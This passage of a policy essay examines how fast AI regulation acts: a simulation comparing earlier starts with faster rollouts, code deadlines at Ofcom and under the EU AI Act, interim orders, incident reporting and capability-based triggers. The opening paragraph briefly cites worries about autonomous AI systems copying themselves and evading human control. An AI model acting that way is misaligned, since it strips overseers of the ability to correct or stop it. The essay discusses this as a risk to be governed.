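Schuett and colleagues worry about AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, or autonomous systems that copy themselves and evade human control. They wrote in 2024 that existing systems did not meaningfully raise the biological risk, and that some other dangers were more speculative. But they noted that a developer might be unable to pay for the worst outcomes, in which case a fine or compensation order would be worth little. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which does not predict that AI will do so, adds that institutions can improve and still fall behind if the power of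 AI systems grows faster than people's ability to control them.

Rinehart replies that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. That holds only if there is enough time to act between detection and damage. For a harm that could spread within days, the first version of the rule has to work, so a regulator needs to check before a company trains or releases the system. Such a rule will sometimes block harmless products, as the 1958 ban on additives did, which is a reason to reserve it for the few harms that nobody could repair.

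### A simulation of starting a year earlier

Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, tried to calculate whether governments gain more from starting regulation earlier or from rolling it out faster. The simulation uses two S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1. The first represents how far AI has spread and reaches its halfway point one year after ChatGPT's launch. It is based on the assumption that the computing power used in training doubles every six months. The second represents how much of AI the law covers, with dates taken from the EU AI Act. Coverage reaches 10% when the Act enters into force, 1.67 years after the launch, and 90% two years later. The "social burden" is the area between the curves while AI is ahead of the law.

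Starting a year earlier cut the burden by 64.2%. Halving the rollout, from two years to one, cut it by 30.3%.

This two-to-one result comes almost entirely from one line of the model, which puts the midpoint of the law's curve at the start date plus half the rollout:

midpoint = L + D/2

If L is the lag before the rollout starts and D is the rollout's length, the midpoint comes L + D/2 after the launch. With the AI Act's dates, that is 1.67 + 1 = 2.67 years. Cutting L by a year makes the midpoint a year earlier, but cutting D by a year makes it only six months earlier. The burden is roughly the distance between the midpoints of the two curves, which begins at 1.67 years, so the first change reduces it by about 60% and the second by about 30%. These hand estimates are nearly the same as the computed results.

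Kim acknowledges that the twofold difference is built into the model, and warns against treating the percentages as predictions. Other reasonable assumptions would give a different answer. For example, if a law protected people only once its rollout was complete, cutting a year from either stage would help equally. The AI Act's rollout has also become longer. Its high-risk duties will now apply three years and four months after the Act entered into force. Halving that period would make the midpoint of the rollout ten months earlier, almost the same effect as starting a year earlier.

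The model also assumes that starting a law earlier means it covers something earlier. Kim recommends beginning with guidelines or other non-binding measures, as Britain did with its five principles, which did not bind any firm.

### Remedies

Regulators could have a code ready by the date the duties apply. Ofcom did this, and large pornography sites complied on time, but the main safety duties did not apply until almost 17 months after the Act passed. Ofcom published its first draft codes two weeks after the Act became law, so it must have written much of them while Parliament was still debating the bill. If regulators also consulted during the debate, a code could be ready much sooner, at the risk of some wasted work if lawmakers changed the bill.

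Regulators have a mixed record of meeting deadlines. Ofcom had 18 months to finish its first codes and did so within 14. The EU's code for general-purpose AI came ten weeks late, and the standards for high-risk systems were so late that lawmakers moved the deadline. The new 15-month limit on GDPR investigations may also be missed, since missing it seems to carry no penalty. Deadlines for firms work better, at least for visible changes. The rush to comply with the GDPR in May 2018 also suggests that a long preparation period may gain little for simple changes, because many firms leave them until the last month.

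The evidence is strongest for interim orders, which restrict conduct before a case is decided. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks of Italy's order, years before a court annulled the fine. But companies can ask judges to suspend costly orders, as Amazon and TikTok did with the orders that came with their fines. A law could help by setting a strict test for suspension where the harm would be irreversible.

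Incident reporting can shorten what Liu calls observational lag, the time authorities take to see a problem, but it doesn't speed up the later stages. The German password case led to a fine 74 days after the company reported the theft, but the Dublin education board's case took seven years. Liu would consider the delay over only when a government changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review or delivers material support, not when it makes announcements or holds early consultations. That is a useful test for California's and New York's new reporting duties, which could otherwise produce reports that nobody acts on.

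A law could also include duties that begin automatically when a model becomes capable enough. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends linking reporting duties and reviews to such thresholds. This would save a round of rule-making because lawmakers would agree on the response in advance, but it is hard to choose what to measure. The AI Act uses the computing power that went into training, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions. Capability tests avoid that problem, but their results depend on the tasks chosen. METR's estimates of how long a task two models could complete shifted by more than half when it changed its set of tasks, so a legal threshold in hours could have switched duties on or off for models that had not changed. A threshold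 therefore works best as a trigger for a prompt expert review, with a regulator free to update the test.

Such reviews need people who understand the models. In a 2020 survey that Johnson and colleagues cite, 21 of 30 national data protection authorities said they lacked sufficient staff, money and technical resources. More staff would not guarantee speed, since Spain outpaced Ireland with a smaller budget, but a regulator that has to hire experts after an incident loses months. Reuel and Undheim propose permanent government committees on AI that regularly consult outside experts, with scheduled revision rounds and a shorter procedure for adopting the committees' recommendations. No regime reviewed here has tried all of these measures together. The shorter procedure would save the most time but would also need the closest supervision, because it removes some of the consultation that lets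 outsiders catch mistakes.
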